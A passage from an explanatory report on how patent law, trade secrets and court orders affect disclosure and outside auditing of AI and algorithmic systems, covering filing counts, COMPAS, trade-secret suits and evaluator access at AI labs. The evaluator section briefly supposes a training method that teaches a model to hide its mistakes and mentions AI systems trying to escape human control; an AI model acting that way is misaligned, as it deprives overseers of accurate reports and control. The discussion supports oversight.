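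The filings fit the hypothetical cases well, since OpenAI mostly patents what its customers can see. But they are weaker evidence of secrecy than they seem, because a company that doesn't file may be sharing its methods openly. DeepSeek has no patents in IFI's count, yet it publishes its models' weights and long technical papers about how it trained them.

The counts themselves also need care:

- IFI CLAIMS released its figures on 28 July 2026, when patent offices had not yet published most applications first filed after January 2025. The 2025 totals therefore probably reflect applications that became public that year, many of them from 2023 or 2024.
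- Anthropic's total depends on who is counting. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) gives 61 patents as of September 2025, mostly in networking, software and computer systems, while GreyB, another patent research firm, gives 39. A portfolio can include patents that a company bought, which reveal nothing about its own research. Purchases may explain some of the networking patents, though that is a guess.
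- A single company can distort the totals. SoftBank published 2,985 generative AI families, virtually all of them filed in 2023, and they account for most of Japan's jump from 398 families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025.
- Chinese companies file mostly at home. IFI found only four US applications from Alibaba in 2025, but WIPO credits its affiliate Ant Group with 353 generative AI families. Only about 9% of all the generative AI families published in 2025 had appeared in two or more jurisdictions.

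Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* treats patent filings as an indication of where companies are directing their research. That is reasonable for Nvidia, which led with 128 US applications on AI agents, but seven filings are too few to infer the research programme of Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers.

The publication delay also helps to explain OpenAI's reputation for avoiding patents. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so an application filed that day would normally have stayed secret until the end of May 2024. By August 2024 the public could see eleven OpenAI patents and applications from that year, and Hughes argued on the IPKat that the reputation was years out of date. When Hughes asked ChatGPT whether OpenAI had any patents, it answered that there were none.

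Later counts confirm Hughes's claim that OpenAI had started to file patent applications, but they also show that Google still files about 25 times as many in the US as OpenAI. Google is much bigger and has many more products, so some of that gap would exist even if the two companies had the same attitude to patents.

### What developers say

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it promised that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world". But in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training method and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. Patent law did not require OpenAI to write that report or limit what it could leave out, which suggests that OpenAI would have kept these details secret whatever patent law required applicants to disclose.

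OpenAI has also pledged to use its patents only defensively, so long as the other party does not threaten it or its users. The pledge makes Hughes's explanation for the quick grants, that OpenAI wants patents it can enforce, a little less likely. But it doesn't rule that explanation out, because the pledge has exceptions and a patent is useful in negotiations even if its owner never sues.

AI developers' dealings with outside testers are recent evidence of how much they value secrecy. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried that the findings might reveal trade secrets.

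Companies do not always give their real reasons for secrecy. A reader on the IPKat blog suggested that OpenAI's main concern was copyright, and that it wanted to restrict access to the collections of copyrighted works it trains on. If so, L includes lawsuits from authors and publishers as well as copying by rivals. Current patent rules hardly affect the lawsuit part of L, since they do not require applicants to name the sources of their training data. A rule that required this could far more than double L.

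### Trade-secret lawsuits

Companies that rely on secrecy have to enforce it in court, usually against former employees and the rivals who hire them. xAI, which has no patents in IFI's count, sued OpenAI in September 2025 and accused it of hiring xAI staff to obtain xAI's trade secrets. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers attribute the growing use of such suits to fierce competition for engineers and the weak protection that other intellectual property law gives AI technology. Lawyers who bring these cases have an interest in describing them as effective, and one recent appeal shows how they can fail.

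CreateAI pioneered self-driving trucks before closing its US trucking business and turning to AI-powered entertainment. Its former chief executive founded Bot Auto, which continued developing autonomous trucks. Brown (2026) explains in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* that CreateAI accused Bot Auto of taking several secrets, including its system for labelling road data. CreateAI's workers had marked objects and hazards in images from thousands of miles of driving to train several convolutional networks to recognise each kind of object and hazard.

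Bot Auto used a single transformer, which could learn much more from unlabelled data. Both companies sorted things into "red" and "green" classes, but the Texas appeal court did not accept that this showed Bot Auto had taken CreateAI's far more detailed system. The evidence also suggested that the labelling rules were of little use to a transformer. CreateAI had shown the positions of the sensors on its trucks in an investor presentation, and the court called an exterior array potentially "no more secret than side-view mirrors of a traditional vehicle".

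The September 2026 ruling concerned only whether the trial judge was wrong to refuse a temporary injunction. The court also relied on the lack of irreparable harm. As Brown stresses, the court did not hold that a secret loses protection when the technology advances.

The two secrets resemble the two invented cases. Anyone can see where a truck's sensors are, so secrecy could not realistically protect the layout, and a patent would have been the only option. The labelling rules were hidden, so secrecy suited them, but they turned out to be worth little to this rival. If they were worth little to other rivals too, CreateAI would have lost little by publishing them.

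### Which explanation fits the record?

Disclosure rules work through L, but developers may have other reasons not to file.

**Undetectable infringement.** In 2019 the USPTO published a sample claim to show examiners what is eligible for a patent. *Ground-Level Pressing Issues at the Intersection of AI and IP* (2021), by Kappos and Kling, former heads of the US and Israeli patent offices, discusses it. The claim covers a way of training a network to find faces. The developer collects pictures of faces, adds altered copies, such as mirrored or rotated ones, and trains the network on these and on pictures without faces. The developer then trains it again, adding the pictures without faces that the network mistook for faces.

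The patent office considers the claim eligible, but a patent on it would be hard to enforce. A rival could follow every step and sell the finished detector, and nothing in the product would reliably reveal the method. The patent owner would need to see the rival's training records, which a court will not normally order a company to hand over on suspicion alone. This difficulty could explain why OpenAI has tended to patent features rather than training methods.

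Kappos and Kling also report that only 1,264 of 339,828 AI patent families, or less than 0.5%, had been litigated, compared with about 1.9% of US patents issued between 2007 and 2016. The AI rate may be low because infringement is rarely detected, because the figure covers families worldwide, or because more than half of all AI patents had appeared only since 2013, leaving less time for lawsuits.

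After *Alice*, doubts about patent eligibility lowered q for many software inventions in the United States. Kappos and Kling wrote that courts and examiners had treated similar technologies unevenly, citing a 2017 ruling against a patent on automatically building groups of machine-learning models. *Recentive* added to the doubts in 2025.

But *Alice* applies to everyone who files in the United States, so it cannot by itself explain why Google applies for hundreds of patents and Anthropic for seven. It also does not apply in China, where DeepSeek could have filed. *Alice* may still affect smaller developers more, since a company with one important method has more to lose from a single bad ruling. The USPTO has taken a friendlier approach to eligibility since *Desjardins*, so if eligibility was holding developers back, they should have filed more from late 2025. The extra applications would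 start to become public in spring 2027.

Hughes notes that a patent can take three to five years to grant, and owners can sue only after grant. By then a developer may have replaced the model many times, which reduces G. The speed of AI development also reduces L, because rivals who read the specification 18 months after filing may already have something better. If both fell to a tenth of their value, the formula would give the same answer as before, so the effect on G and L discourages filing only if G falls by a larger proportion. That is plausible because rivals can learn from an application as soon as it is public, while the owner has to wait for the grant. Speed also makes the time researchers spend with patent lawyers a relatively greater burden.

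A patent can be worth having for defensive reasons even if its owner never detects an infringer, because a company with a large portfolio can threaten to sue back or trade licences. Google has applied to patent training methods that would be hard to detect in a rival's product, including distillation and the DeepMind method for preserving old skills. For the hidden training method in the first invented case, the expected gain of $5 million is $5 million less than L, so a bargaining value of $6 million would make filing worthwhile.

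Iacurci of IFI CLAIMS describes strategies ranging from a robust patent portfolio, to "a few defensive patents", to heavier reliance on trade secrets. The defensive value of patents probably explains much of the difference between older technology companies, which have competed over patents for decades, and the newer AI laboratories. A developer that only wants to stop others from patenting its method can publish a paper, which is cheaper than getting a patent.

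Keller (2026), in *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, argues that patent filings now serve as an enormous open-source intelligence database, and that the audience for them has changed. Quinn (2026), in *The Patent Disclosure Trap*, warns that AI could weaken the economic basis of drug discovery even as it helps produce new medicines. Both are opinion pieces, but the concern about copying is sensible. A rival once needed specialists to read thousands of applications, but a language model can now do much of that work cheaply. This raises L without any change in the law.

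Of the five explanations, only fear of copying depends directly on what a specification contains, and today's disclosure rules can account for only part of that loss. These rules let a developer leave out its weights, its data sources and, in practice, its best settings. Most of L for a training method comes from revealing the central idea, which any patent system must make an applicant disclose. So the present rules probably cause little secrecy beyond what the basic requirement to publish would cause anyway. A much stricter rule might cause more, especially if developers had to reveal where their data came from.

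### Studies of earlier rule changes

Researchers cannot directly measure how much secrecy a given rule produces, because they can count patents but not the inventions that companies kept secret. Several studies have examined the question indirectly.

The USPTO's *Adjusting to Alice* (2020), from its chief economist's office, compared examiners' first decisions on applications before and after the 2014 *Alice* ruling. In affected technologies, the chance of an eligibility rejection rose by 31% over the 18 months after the ruling. It fell by 25% in the year after the USPTO issued new guidance in January 2019. The study did not measure how many inventors chose not to file as a result of these changes.

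The 18-month publication rule is a closer parallel to a stricter disclosure duty, because it let rivals learn more, and sooner. Before the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, the US office kept applications secret until grant. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compares US patents that the change affected with European patents on the same inventions, which it did not affect. After the change, US patents received more citations from later inventors, and received them sooner. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications. The rule brought publication forward the most in fields with longer grant delays, and listed companies increased their research spending by 4% for each standard deviation of extra delay in their field.

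These results are evidence against the fear that earlier disclosure seriously harms innovation. They are weaker evidence about secrecy, since a company could spend more on research while filing patents on less of it. Applicants that cared most about secrecy could also ask for nonpublication, an option that a stricter rule on what patents must disclose might not offer.

Today's AI developers look fairly ordinary in their use of secrecy, which surveys suggest was common long before AI. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) drew on a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in US manufacturing. In most industries, the laboratories relied most on secrecy and being first to market, and least on patents. Apart from preventing copying, their main reasons for patenting were to block rivals' patents, strengthen their negotiating position and avoid being sued.

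The oldest and most direct evidence on what causes secrecy comes from *Innovation without Patents* (Moser, 2012), which studied more than 7,000 British and American inventions shown at world's fairs between 1851 and 1915. The exhibits included unpatented inventions, which patent databases leave out, and in 1851 these made up 89% of the British exhibits. Moser found that inventors' decisions to file depended on how well secrecy worked, and that differences between British and American patent law had little effect. Chemical makers patented little at first, because rivals could not easily work out what was in a dye or a medicine. They turned towards patents as chemical analysis improved, particularly after the publication of the periodic table in 1869.

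Moser's evidence comes from world's fairs rather than AI laboratories, and the inventions exhibited there were probably easier to understand than average. But it suggests that developers would be more likely to patent hidden training methods if outsiders could reliably work out from a model's answers how it had been trained. Developers would then find it easier to catch infringers and harder to keep their own methods secret. For the hidden training method in the first invented case, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 25% would be enough to make filing worthwhile, with no change in the disclosure rules.

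## Can outsiders audit a patented system more easily than a secret one?

A patent makes some parts of an audit easier, such as knowing what to ask about a method and discussing it in public. But an auditor still needs the developer's consent or a court order to examine the system itself, and holding a patent doesn't oblige the developer to consent.

### Eric Loomis's risk score

Concern about secret algorithms in the United States comes largely from criminal cases. Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included ratings from COMPAS, a Northpointe program that uses a person's criminal record and an interview to rate their risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis rated high on all three of the program's scales. The judge cited these ratings, along with his record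 and the seriousness of the crime, in refusing probation, and sentenced him to a total of eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Northpointe regarded its way of weighing the answers as a trade secret, so Loomis couldn't find out how the program had reached its ratings. His expert witness pointed out that the court didn't know whether the program had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis argued that the secrecy violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information.

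In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), all seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's argument. He had the same copy of the COMPAS assessment as the judge, and it listed 21 questions with his answers, including the number of times police had arrested him (12). He could have corrected a wrong answer or argued that other facts made the score misleading. But the court ruled that a judge may not treat the score as the deciding factor, and that the sentencing report must warn that the company has invoked secrecy and that nobody has yet validated the program on a Wisconsin population. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the developer of COMPAS said he had not designed it for sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

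The weak point in the court's reasoning is that a defendant who can see the inputs still doesn't know which ones matter. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment after the parole board turned him down. Without the weights, he couldn't show that the mistake changed his score.

Secrecy was less of an obstacle to studying COMPAS as a whole. The news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what they did afterwards. It found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis. ProPublica didn't need the formula, but it did need a public body to release the scores. Private employers and lenders usually have no duty to release theirs.

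A patent on COMPAS would probably not have helped Loomis. A US court might well have ruled that a weighted sum of answers is an abstract idea and so can't be patented. Even if Northpointe had obtained a patent, the specification would only have had to teach a way to compute a score, not disclose the weights the company was using when the judge sentenced Loomis.

In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, a 2018 law article, Rebecca Wexler describes how developers of such tools refuse to give details to defendants and their lawyers. She argues that courts should not recognise any trade-secret privilege in criminal cases, because it has little historical basis, harms defendants and protects companies more than ordinary trade-secret law does. A judge can instead order disclosure and forbid the defence to share the information. Samuelson (2017), in *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal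 Cases*, adds that judges created the privilege in most states, so judges can correct it.

Companies reply that they wouldn't invest in these tools if rivals could copy them. The law professor Natalie Ram disputes this in *Innovating Criminal Justice*, arguing that well-designed tools can be produced without secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg make a narrower argument that is harder to answer. They argue that when a public agency commissions a custom system, the contract price already covers the cost of inventing it. They accept that the investment argument is stronger for a product that a company develops at its own expense and sells to many customers, which is how most large AI models reach the market.

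### Evaluators inside the AI companies

A similar conflict now affects the outside evaluators AI companies invite to examine their models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But in October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were particularly worried that evaluators working inside one company could take its secrets to a rival. The measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

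A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the company considers crucial intellectual property, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. Suppose a developer finds a cheaper way to train a model on its own outputs, and an evaluator suspects that the method also teaches the model to hide its mistakes. The evaluator can't explain the suspicion in public without describing the method.

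The companies' positions may have changed during the talks. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to veto entire reports, that it normally cuts confidential details from them, and that evaluators are free to disclose when the cuts are large.

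Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from the non-profit METR was starting to get employee-like access. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it might help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative to those conclusions. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's agreement let it disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on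 them. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

This arrangement is much better than no access, but it requires readers to trust METR. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgment, because the science is young and has no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Her argument is strongest when an evaluator and a company disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders need the evidence to judge who is right.

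More patents would probably have made little difference to METR's report. A company's computing power use and research speed are not inventions, so it could patent every training method it had and still keep both secret.

Employees are another possible source of information. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, looks to whistleblowers because she doubts that legislators will act. Since 2016, US law has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official in order to report a suspected violation of the law. That protection may not cover an employee worried about an AI system that is dangerous but legal.

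### What the auditor gains from a patent

Once a patent office publishes a specification, the information in it is no longer a trade secret. The Federal Circuit treated this as well established in *Ultimax Cement v. CTS Cement* (2009). Confidentiality agreements also normally exclude public information. An evaluator could therefore describe a patented training method in a report and explain why it seems risky, even if the developer would prefer it didn't.

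However, the developer can still keep secret whether it uses the method. Anyone may discuss the distillation technique in Google's European application, but an evaluator who learned inside Google whether a particular model had been through that process would probably need permission to say so. Whether the technique was used may be the fact that matters for judging that model.

A specification also helps an auditor ask specific questions, which are harder to answer vaguely. An auditor who had read the Whisper patent could ask OpenAI whether it ever compared the training data with the test sets, which the patent does not make clear. They could also ask whether the recordings wrongly labelled as Welsh were still in the training data for the next version. Evaluators often have only a few weeks, so it helps to know in advance that a particular problem existed.

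Patents can also be evidence of what a company knew. In its April 2023 patent application for Whisper, OpenAI reported that the model tends to repeat itself. If a customer lost money in 2024 because a transcript had this fault, OpenAI could hardly argue that nobody at the company had known about it. US evidence rules generally let one side in a lawsuit use the other side's own statements against it.

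Patent passages are limited evidence, since they may describe predicted results or be reused from another application. A specification's criticisms of earlier systems are partly advocacy, because the applicant wants its invention to look like an improvement. The patent is often not the earliest record either. OpenAI's research paper described Whisper's repetition problem four months before the patent application. A company that expects its patents to be used in lawsuits also has a reason to leave out failures, which the disclosure rules seldom require it to include.

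### Patented and still secret

A company can have patents and still refuse scrutiny, as the DNA software company Cybergenetics did. Its program TrueAllele estimates how likely it is that a particular person's DNA is in a mixture from several people. In Billy Ray Johnson's case, it gave results for 33 mixtures, eight of which linked him to the three crimes in question, and the jury convicted him largely on this evidence. Cybergenetics has US patents on methods of analysing DNA mixtures, but it treated the program's source code as a trade secret, and for years no outsider examined it. In a later federal case, *United States v. Ellis*, the judge ordered the company to disclose the code to the defence. The judge's power to do this came from criminal procedure, not from the patents.

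A defendant may want the code as well as the published method because a program doesn't always match its description. Most modern AI systems are even harder to audit, because their behaviour depends mainly on weights that are in neither the specification nor the source code.

Developers often use contracts to forbid the reverse engineering that trade-secret law allows. Cofone and Strandburg note that ChatGPT's terms of use include such a clause. They also explain that reverse engineering an AI system is difficult even without one. A competitor can buy a machine and take it apart, but a lender's scoring system produces separate decisions about thousands of people, and often only the lender can see them all.

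| What the auditor wants to do | System with no patents | System with a patent on one method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send test queries | Allowed within the developer's terms of use | The same |
| Read how the method works | Only if the developer or a leak reveals it | Yes, usually 18 months after filing |
| Discuss the method in public | Not if the auditor learned it in confidence | Yes |
| Learn whether the current model uses it | Only from the developer or a court case | Usually the same |
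| Examine weights, data and test records | With consent or a court order | The same |
| Rebuild the method and test it | Lawful if the auditor worked it out independently | May infringe in the US; often lawful in Europe |

### Can an auditor rebuild a patented method?

The last row of the table is the only one where a patent can leave the auditor worse off. The image company's method trains a network partly on the network's own guesses about unlabelled pictures. An auditor who suspects that this multiplies the network's early mistakes about people with darker skin could train one network with the method and another without it, then compare their errors. The specification is a good guide to doing this. But anyone who carries out the steps of a claim in the United States without permission infringes the patent, even if they sell nothing and publish the results for free. If the company had kept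 the method secret and the auditor had worked it out independently, the same experiment would have been lawful.

US courts recognise an exemption for experiments, but it is very narrow. In *Madey v. Duke* (2002), the physicist John Madey sued Duke University, where he had run a laser laboratory, because it kept using equipment covered by his patents after he left. The trial judge excused most of this use as academic research. The Federal Circuit disagreed and limited the exemption to acts "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". The court reasoned that research is part of a university's business because it educates students and attracts grants. That reasoning would apply even more clearly to a firm that sells audits, and probably to a non-profit whose purpose is to evaluate AI.

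The exemption was originally much more useful to auditors. In 1813, Justice Joseph Story wrote in *Whittemore v. Cutter* that Congress could not have meant to punish someone who built a patented machine only for philosophical experiments or to find out whether it did what the patent described, which is close to an audit.

Some US auditors have other protection. If the federal government, or a contractor acting with its authorisation, uses a patented invention, the owner can claim compensation from the government but can't stop the work. State universities are largely immune from patent damages. A separate law protects experiments reasonably related to a submission to the federal drug regulator, which can include tests of medical devices. An independent team that rebuilds a chatbot's training method has none of these defences.

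European law is more generous. Germany, France and the United Kingdom all exempt experiments relating to the subject matter of the invention, and so does the agreement that governs the Unified Patent Court, which hears patent cases for many EU countries. The main distinction is between research on an invention and research with it. The auditor who trains two networks to study the image company's method is doing research on the invention. An auditor who examines a bank's model with a patented bias-detection tool is only using the tool, and would need a licence.

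European courts have disagreed about whether tests for a regulator or customer infringe a patent. In two 1990s cases about clinical trials, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed experiments that sought new knowledge about a patented drug, even when the company had a commercial aim. An English court had been stricter in *Monsanto v. Stauffer* (1985), which concerned field trials of a weedkiller. It allowed trials to discover something unknown but not trials to show a third party that the product worked as its maker claimed. Under the English court's reasoning, an auditor looking for unknown failures would be at less risk of infringement than one certifying that a rebuilt system meets a standard. The UK has since relaxed its rule for trials of medicines, but not specifically for software.

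Japan's patent law also exempts experiments and research, and China's exempts use solely for scientific research and experiment. An audit team with staff in several countries could therefore reduce its risk by doing the training outside the United States, since a US patent does not normally cover work done elsewhere.

No patent owner is publicly known to have sued someone for auditing an AI system, probably because most auditors query a system they have permission to use or download weights the developer has released, and neither normally infringes a patent. Suing an independent auditor would also bring the owner little money and a lot of bad publicity. Companies have instead used contract law against outside researchers. In 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published reports on hate speech on the platform, partly for collecting posts automatically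 in breach of X's terms of use. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024.

It is harder to tell how many projects the fear of a patent suit has prevented. A 2005 survey of biomedical researchers by Walsh, Cho and Cohen suggests that the number may be small. About 1% of the academic scientists reported a delay because of others' patents, and none had abandoned a project for that reason. Other researchers had refused about one in five of their latest requests for materials such as cell lines. If AI is similar, difficulty getting weights and data will delay auditors more than patents will.

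### What courts can order

Courts can force a company to reveal how its system works, but patent suits are not well suited to auditors. The accused infringer usually has to reveal more than the patent owner. In the federal court that covers Silicon Valley, an accused company must produce source code or other documents that show how the disputed parts of its product work. The owner's product is examined only for particular purposes, such as proving lost sales or showing the International Trade Commission that the owner has a US industry based on the patent.

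Only a few people see this material. Under the same court's model confidentiality order, the other side's lawyers and approved experts inspect source code on a computer in a secure room without internet access, and can print only limited parts. They may use what they learn only for the case. An expert who noticed that an AI model made dangerous mistakes could not normally warn the public, and might not look for mistakes unrelated to the claim.

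A trade-secret suit can cover parts of a system that no patent describes. The plaintiff has to say what its secrets are, and the two sides then compare them with what the defendant built. California law requires the plaintiff to identify the secrets with reasonable particularity before it can demand the defendant's documents, so that it can't search a rival's files before deciding what was secret. When Waymo sued Uber over self-driving technology in 2017, it listed 121 secrets, and the judge made it choose fewer than ten for trial. Courts also have a stronger reason to seal documents and close the courtroom than they do in patent suits, because a trade secret loses its protection once it is published.

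In both kinds of suit, outsiders learn about the systems mostly from the published rulings. The ruling on CreateAI's trucks revealed that the company had used many separate networks and detailed labelling rules, but not the rules themselves. Journalists and researchers can ask a judge to unseal documents. Their claim is strong for documents the judge relied on for a decision, but weak for files the parties only exchanged, which include most of the code and data.

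Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) write in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* that a high-stakes lawsuit or accident investigation would probably require disclosure of source code, training data and test data. They caution that in other situations source code may explain little about how a system works overall. Code is most informative when people wrote the program's rules themselves.

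New York City's medical examiner wrote the Forensic Statistical Tool to analyse DNA mixtures and resisted showing the code to defendants. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to give the code to one defendant's lawyers under a confidentiality order, and their expert found that the program dropped some of the DNA data from its calculations without telling the user. A patent specification that described the method correctly could easily have omitted that step. ProPublica then asked the judge to lift the order, and in 2017 she did, so anyone can now read the code.

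## Should patent law demand more disclosure for AI?

Court orders open a developer's files to a few lawyers and experts, usually for one dispute. A stricter patent rule would inform more people, because anyone could read what it made developers reveal. Lawmakers could require applicants to describe their inventions in more detail, submit data or a model, or keep their patents up to date. But proposals for such rules are mostly meant to help examiners and other inventors, so it isn't obvious what an auditor would gain from each one.

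### The case for asking more

The best-known proposal comes from *Artificial Intelligence Inventions & Patent Disclosure* (Ebrahim, 2020), which is mainly about inventions people make with the help of AI, and less about patents on AI itself. If a drug company asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein and the model proposes one, the company can file the same application as if its chemists had thought of it, because patentability in US law doesn't depend on the tools used to make an invention.

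Ebrahim sees two problems with disclosure for AI-assisted inventions. First, AI can produce plausible inventions that nobody has made or tested, in numbers that would strain the patent office, and examiners can't be expected to identify them all. Second, even a company that discloses its use of AI may be unable to tell readers how to repeat what it did, since a diagram of a neural network does not explain how its weights led to a particular molecule. Ebrahim proposes incentives for applicants who disclose more, and a data deposit.

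The argument is weak for the molecule, because a chemist who has the structure can usually make it without knowing who or what thought of it. The argument is much stronger when the claim covers a trained model, because the reader then has to repeat the training. This is also the case an auditor cares about.

A duty to disclose AI use would also make applicants nervous, because US law requires a human inventor and admitting that a model did most of the work could put the patent at risk. Rai's *The Reliability Response* presents evidence that this fear may already be discouraging openness about AI use.

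*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that insurers, investors and customers should have standard information about AI risks. Developers object that this would expose their secrets. The paper replies that patents already show how to balance transparency and protection. It adds that drug companies' research spending rose from $38 billion in 2000 to more than $300 billion in 2023 while they disclosed their trial methods, regulatory milestones and scientific uncertainties.

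The spending figures show that an industry can grow while disclosing a lot, but they are not good evidence about patent law, because most of the items on that list come from drug regulation and reports to investors. For AI, Tomei and colleagues recommend disclosing processes rather than technical specifications, which is close to the opposite of what a patent contains. Even in medicine, the balance is less tidy than they suggest. Morten (2026), in the Iowa Law Review, describes a large body of information about patented drugs that their owners give to the US drug regulator in secret. A drug patent identifies the molecule, but much of what an auditor would ask for, such as late-stage safety data, can stay in the regulator's files.

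### The case for leaving the rule alone

W. Keith Robinson, a law professor, argued in 2022 that the enablement rule should not change for AI. In his view, the rule's main purpose is to stop inventors from claiming more than they have disclosed, and it does that adequately. Examiners and courts seldom reject or cancel patents for lack of enablement, and he found nothing to suggest that AI inventors had more trouble with it than others.

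Robinson, like many others, doubts that engineers learn much from patents, which normally contain far less detail than scientific articles. Applicants would therefore need more time and money to write longer specifications that would help few readers. He expects applicants either to want broader claims in exchange, which would hinder later inventors, or to file less. He mentions a discontinued patent office programme that encouraged applicants to include a glossary of key terms, and observes that longer disclosures are not always better.

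Whether more disclosure leads to broader claims depends on how lawmakers write the rule. If the standard stays the same and applicants write more, the extra text can support a broader claim. If the standard rises, every claim needs more support, so the same specification allows only a narrower claim. Robinson's worry applies if the standard stays the same, but most reformers want to raise it.

His claim that the rule seldom has much effect also needs qualifying. John Allison and Lisa Ouellette's study of court rulings, which he cites, found that software patents were among those less likely to survive a challenge based on the disclosure rules. The rule may seem lax at the patent office but still matter when a patent is valuable enough to litigate.

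Robinson wanted courts to wait and see, partly because he thought patent policy should deal with narrow AI, such as programs that play one game, rather than general systems that might be a century away. That premise is outdated now that general-purpose models exist. His legal argument doesn't depend on it, because a claim to a way of training a general-purpose model still has to match what the specification teaches.

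Most of the people who answered the US patent office agreed with him. In August 2019 the office asked for comments on patenting AI inventions, including how applicants could best meet the enablement rule given how unpredictable some AI systems are. In October it asked about other kinds of intellectual property. According to Covington (2020), a law firm, the two requests drew nearly 200 comments, which the office summarised in a report a year later. JD Supra, a site where law firms publish briefings, quotes the report's finding of "a general sense" that existing US law is "calibrated correctly" for AI.

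The replies are good evidence that applicants could accept the rules, but weaker evidence on whether the public learns enough, because many respondents file patents or advise those who do. Maslon's *USPTO Releases Report on Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Policy* (2020) lists them as companies, trade organisations, bar associations, law firms and academics. Some commenters thought AI was different because it can learn and retrain. According to Foley, another law firm, they wanted new rights to protect AI data, which would move the law in the opposite direction from a data deposit.

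### How inventors deposit a microbe

The data deposit is modelled on the deposit of biological samples. Suppose a company isolates a bacterium from soil, mutates it and selects a strain that makes a new antibiotic. WIPO's *Further Study on the Sufficiency of Disclosure (Part I)* (2022) explains that a written description may not be enough, because another scientist might never get the same strain from the soil, however carefully the company describes its work. Most countries therefore take a deposited sample into account when deciding whether the applicant has disclosed enough.

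Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, the company does not have to deposit a sample in every country where it wants a patent. It sends one sample to an international depositary authority, usually a collection of living cells run by a scientific institution, and all member countries recognise the deposit. The depository checks that the sample is alive, gives it a number and keeps it for at least 30 years. The company puts the number in its application. Most patent laws require the deposit by the filing date, although the US patent office accepts a later deposit.

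The treaty leaves the question of who gets the sample, and when, largely to national law. In Europe anyone can request it once the office publishes the application. They must promise not to pass it on and, at least until grant, to use it only for experiments. Before grant, the applicant can also restrict the sample to an independent expert. In the United States the public gets access when the office grants the patent, and the owner must then drop nearly all restrictions. The depository normally tells the owner who has received a sample.

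Few people check that a deposited sample is the right one. Patent offices can request a sample, but WIPO notes that they usually have no facilities for testing it. A deposit also doesn't replace the written description or justify a broad claim. In *Wands*, the hepatitis case behind the US test for undue experimentation, the applicants had deposited one cell line, and the dispute was about the other antibodies they claimed.

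### Moving from microbes to models

Mondaq's *Training Data in Patent Specifications* describes depositing training data as an option that people have "floated" for private datasets. If a developer trained on a public dataset, naming it should be enough. If the developer collected the data itself, a depository could hold a copy. Depositories could also hold model weights.

| Step | Training dataset | Weights |
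| --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the deposit? | A secure archive with legal permission to keep copies | An archive that can also run the model, since few people who ask will own the hardware for a large one |
| When can outsiders get it? | At publication or grant, when the developer may already be using newer data | At publication or grant, when the model may be out of use |
| Who may ask? | Anyone, unless privacy or copyright law prevents it | Anyone, which amounts to releasing the model, or approved experts only |
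| On what terms? | Experiments only, a promise that is hard to police once a copy leaves the archive | The same, perhaps with a ban on removing safeguards |
| Who checks it? | Nobody can easily confirm that the developer trained on this data | The archive can repeat the tests reported in the specification and compare the scores |

The weights have the advantage in the last row. A depository that confirms a bacterium is alive may still not know whether it makes the antibiotic. But it could run a deposited speech model on the patent's test recordings and check whether the error rates match those in the patent.

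The legal reason for requiring deposits applies less easily to AI. Patent law requires inventors to deposit a microbe when a written description wouldn't enable a skilled reader to make it, but for most AI models a description is enough. Two teams, for example, built systems like Whisper without OpenAI's training data. In the 1991 case about a genetically altered cell, the court decided that the patent owner did not have to deposit its cells. Similarly, the EPO's guidance calls for the characteristics of training data but usually not the dataset itself. A deposit rule closely modelled on the Budapest Treaty would therefore apply to few AI patents.

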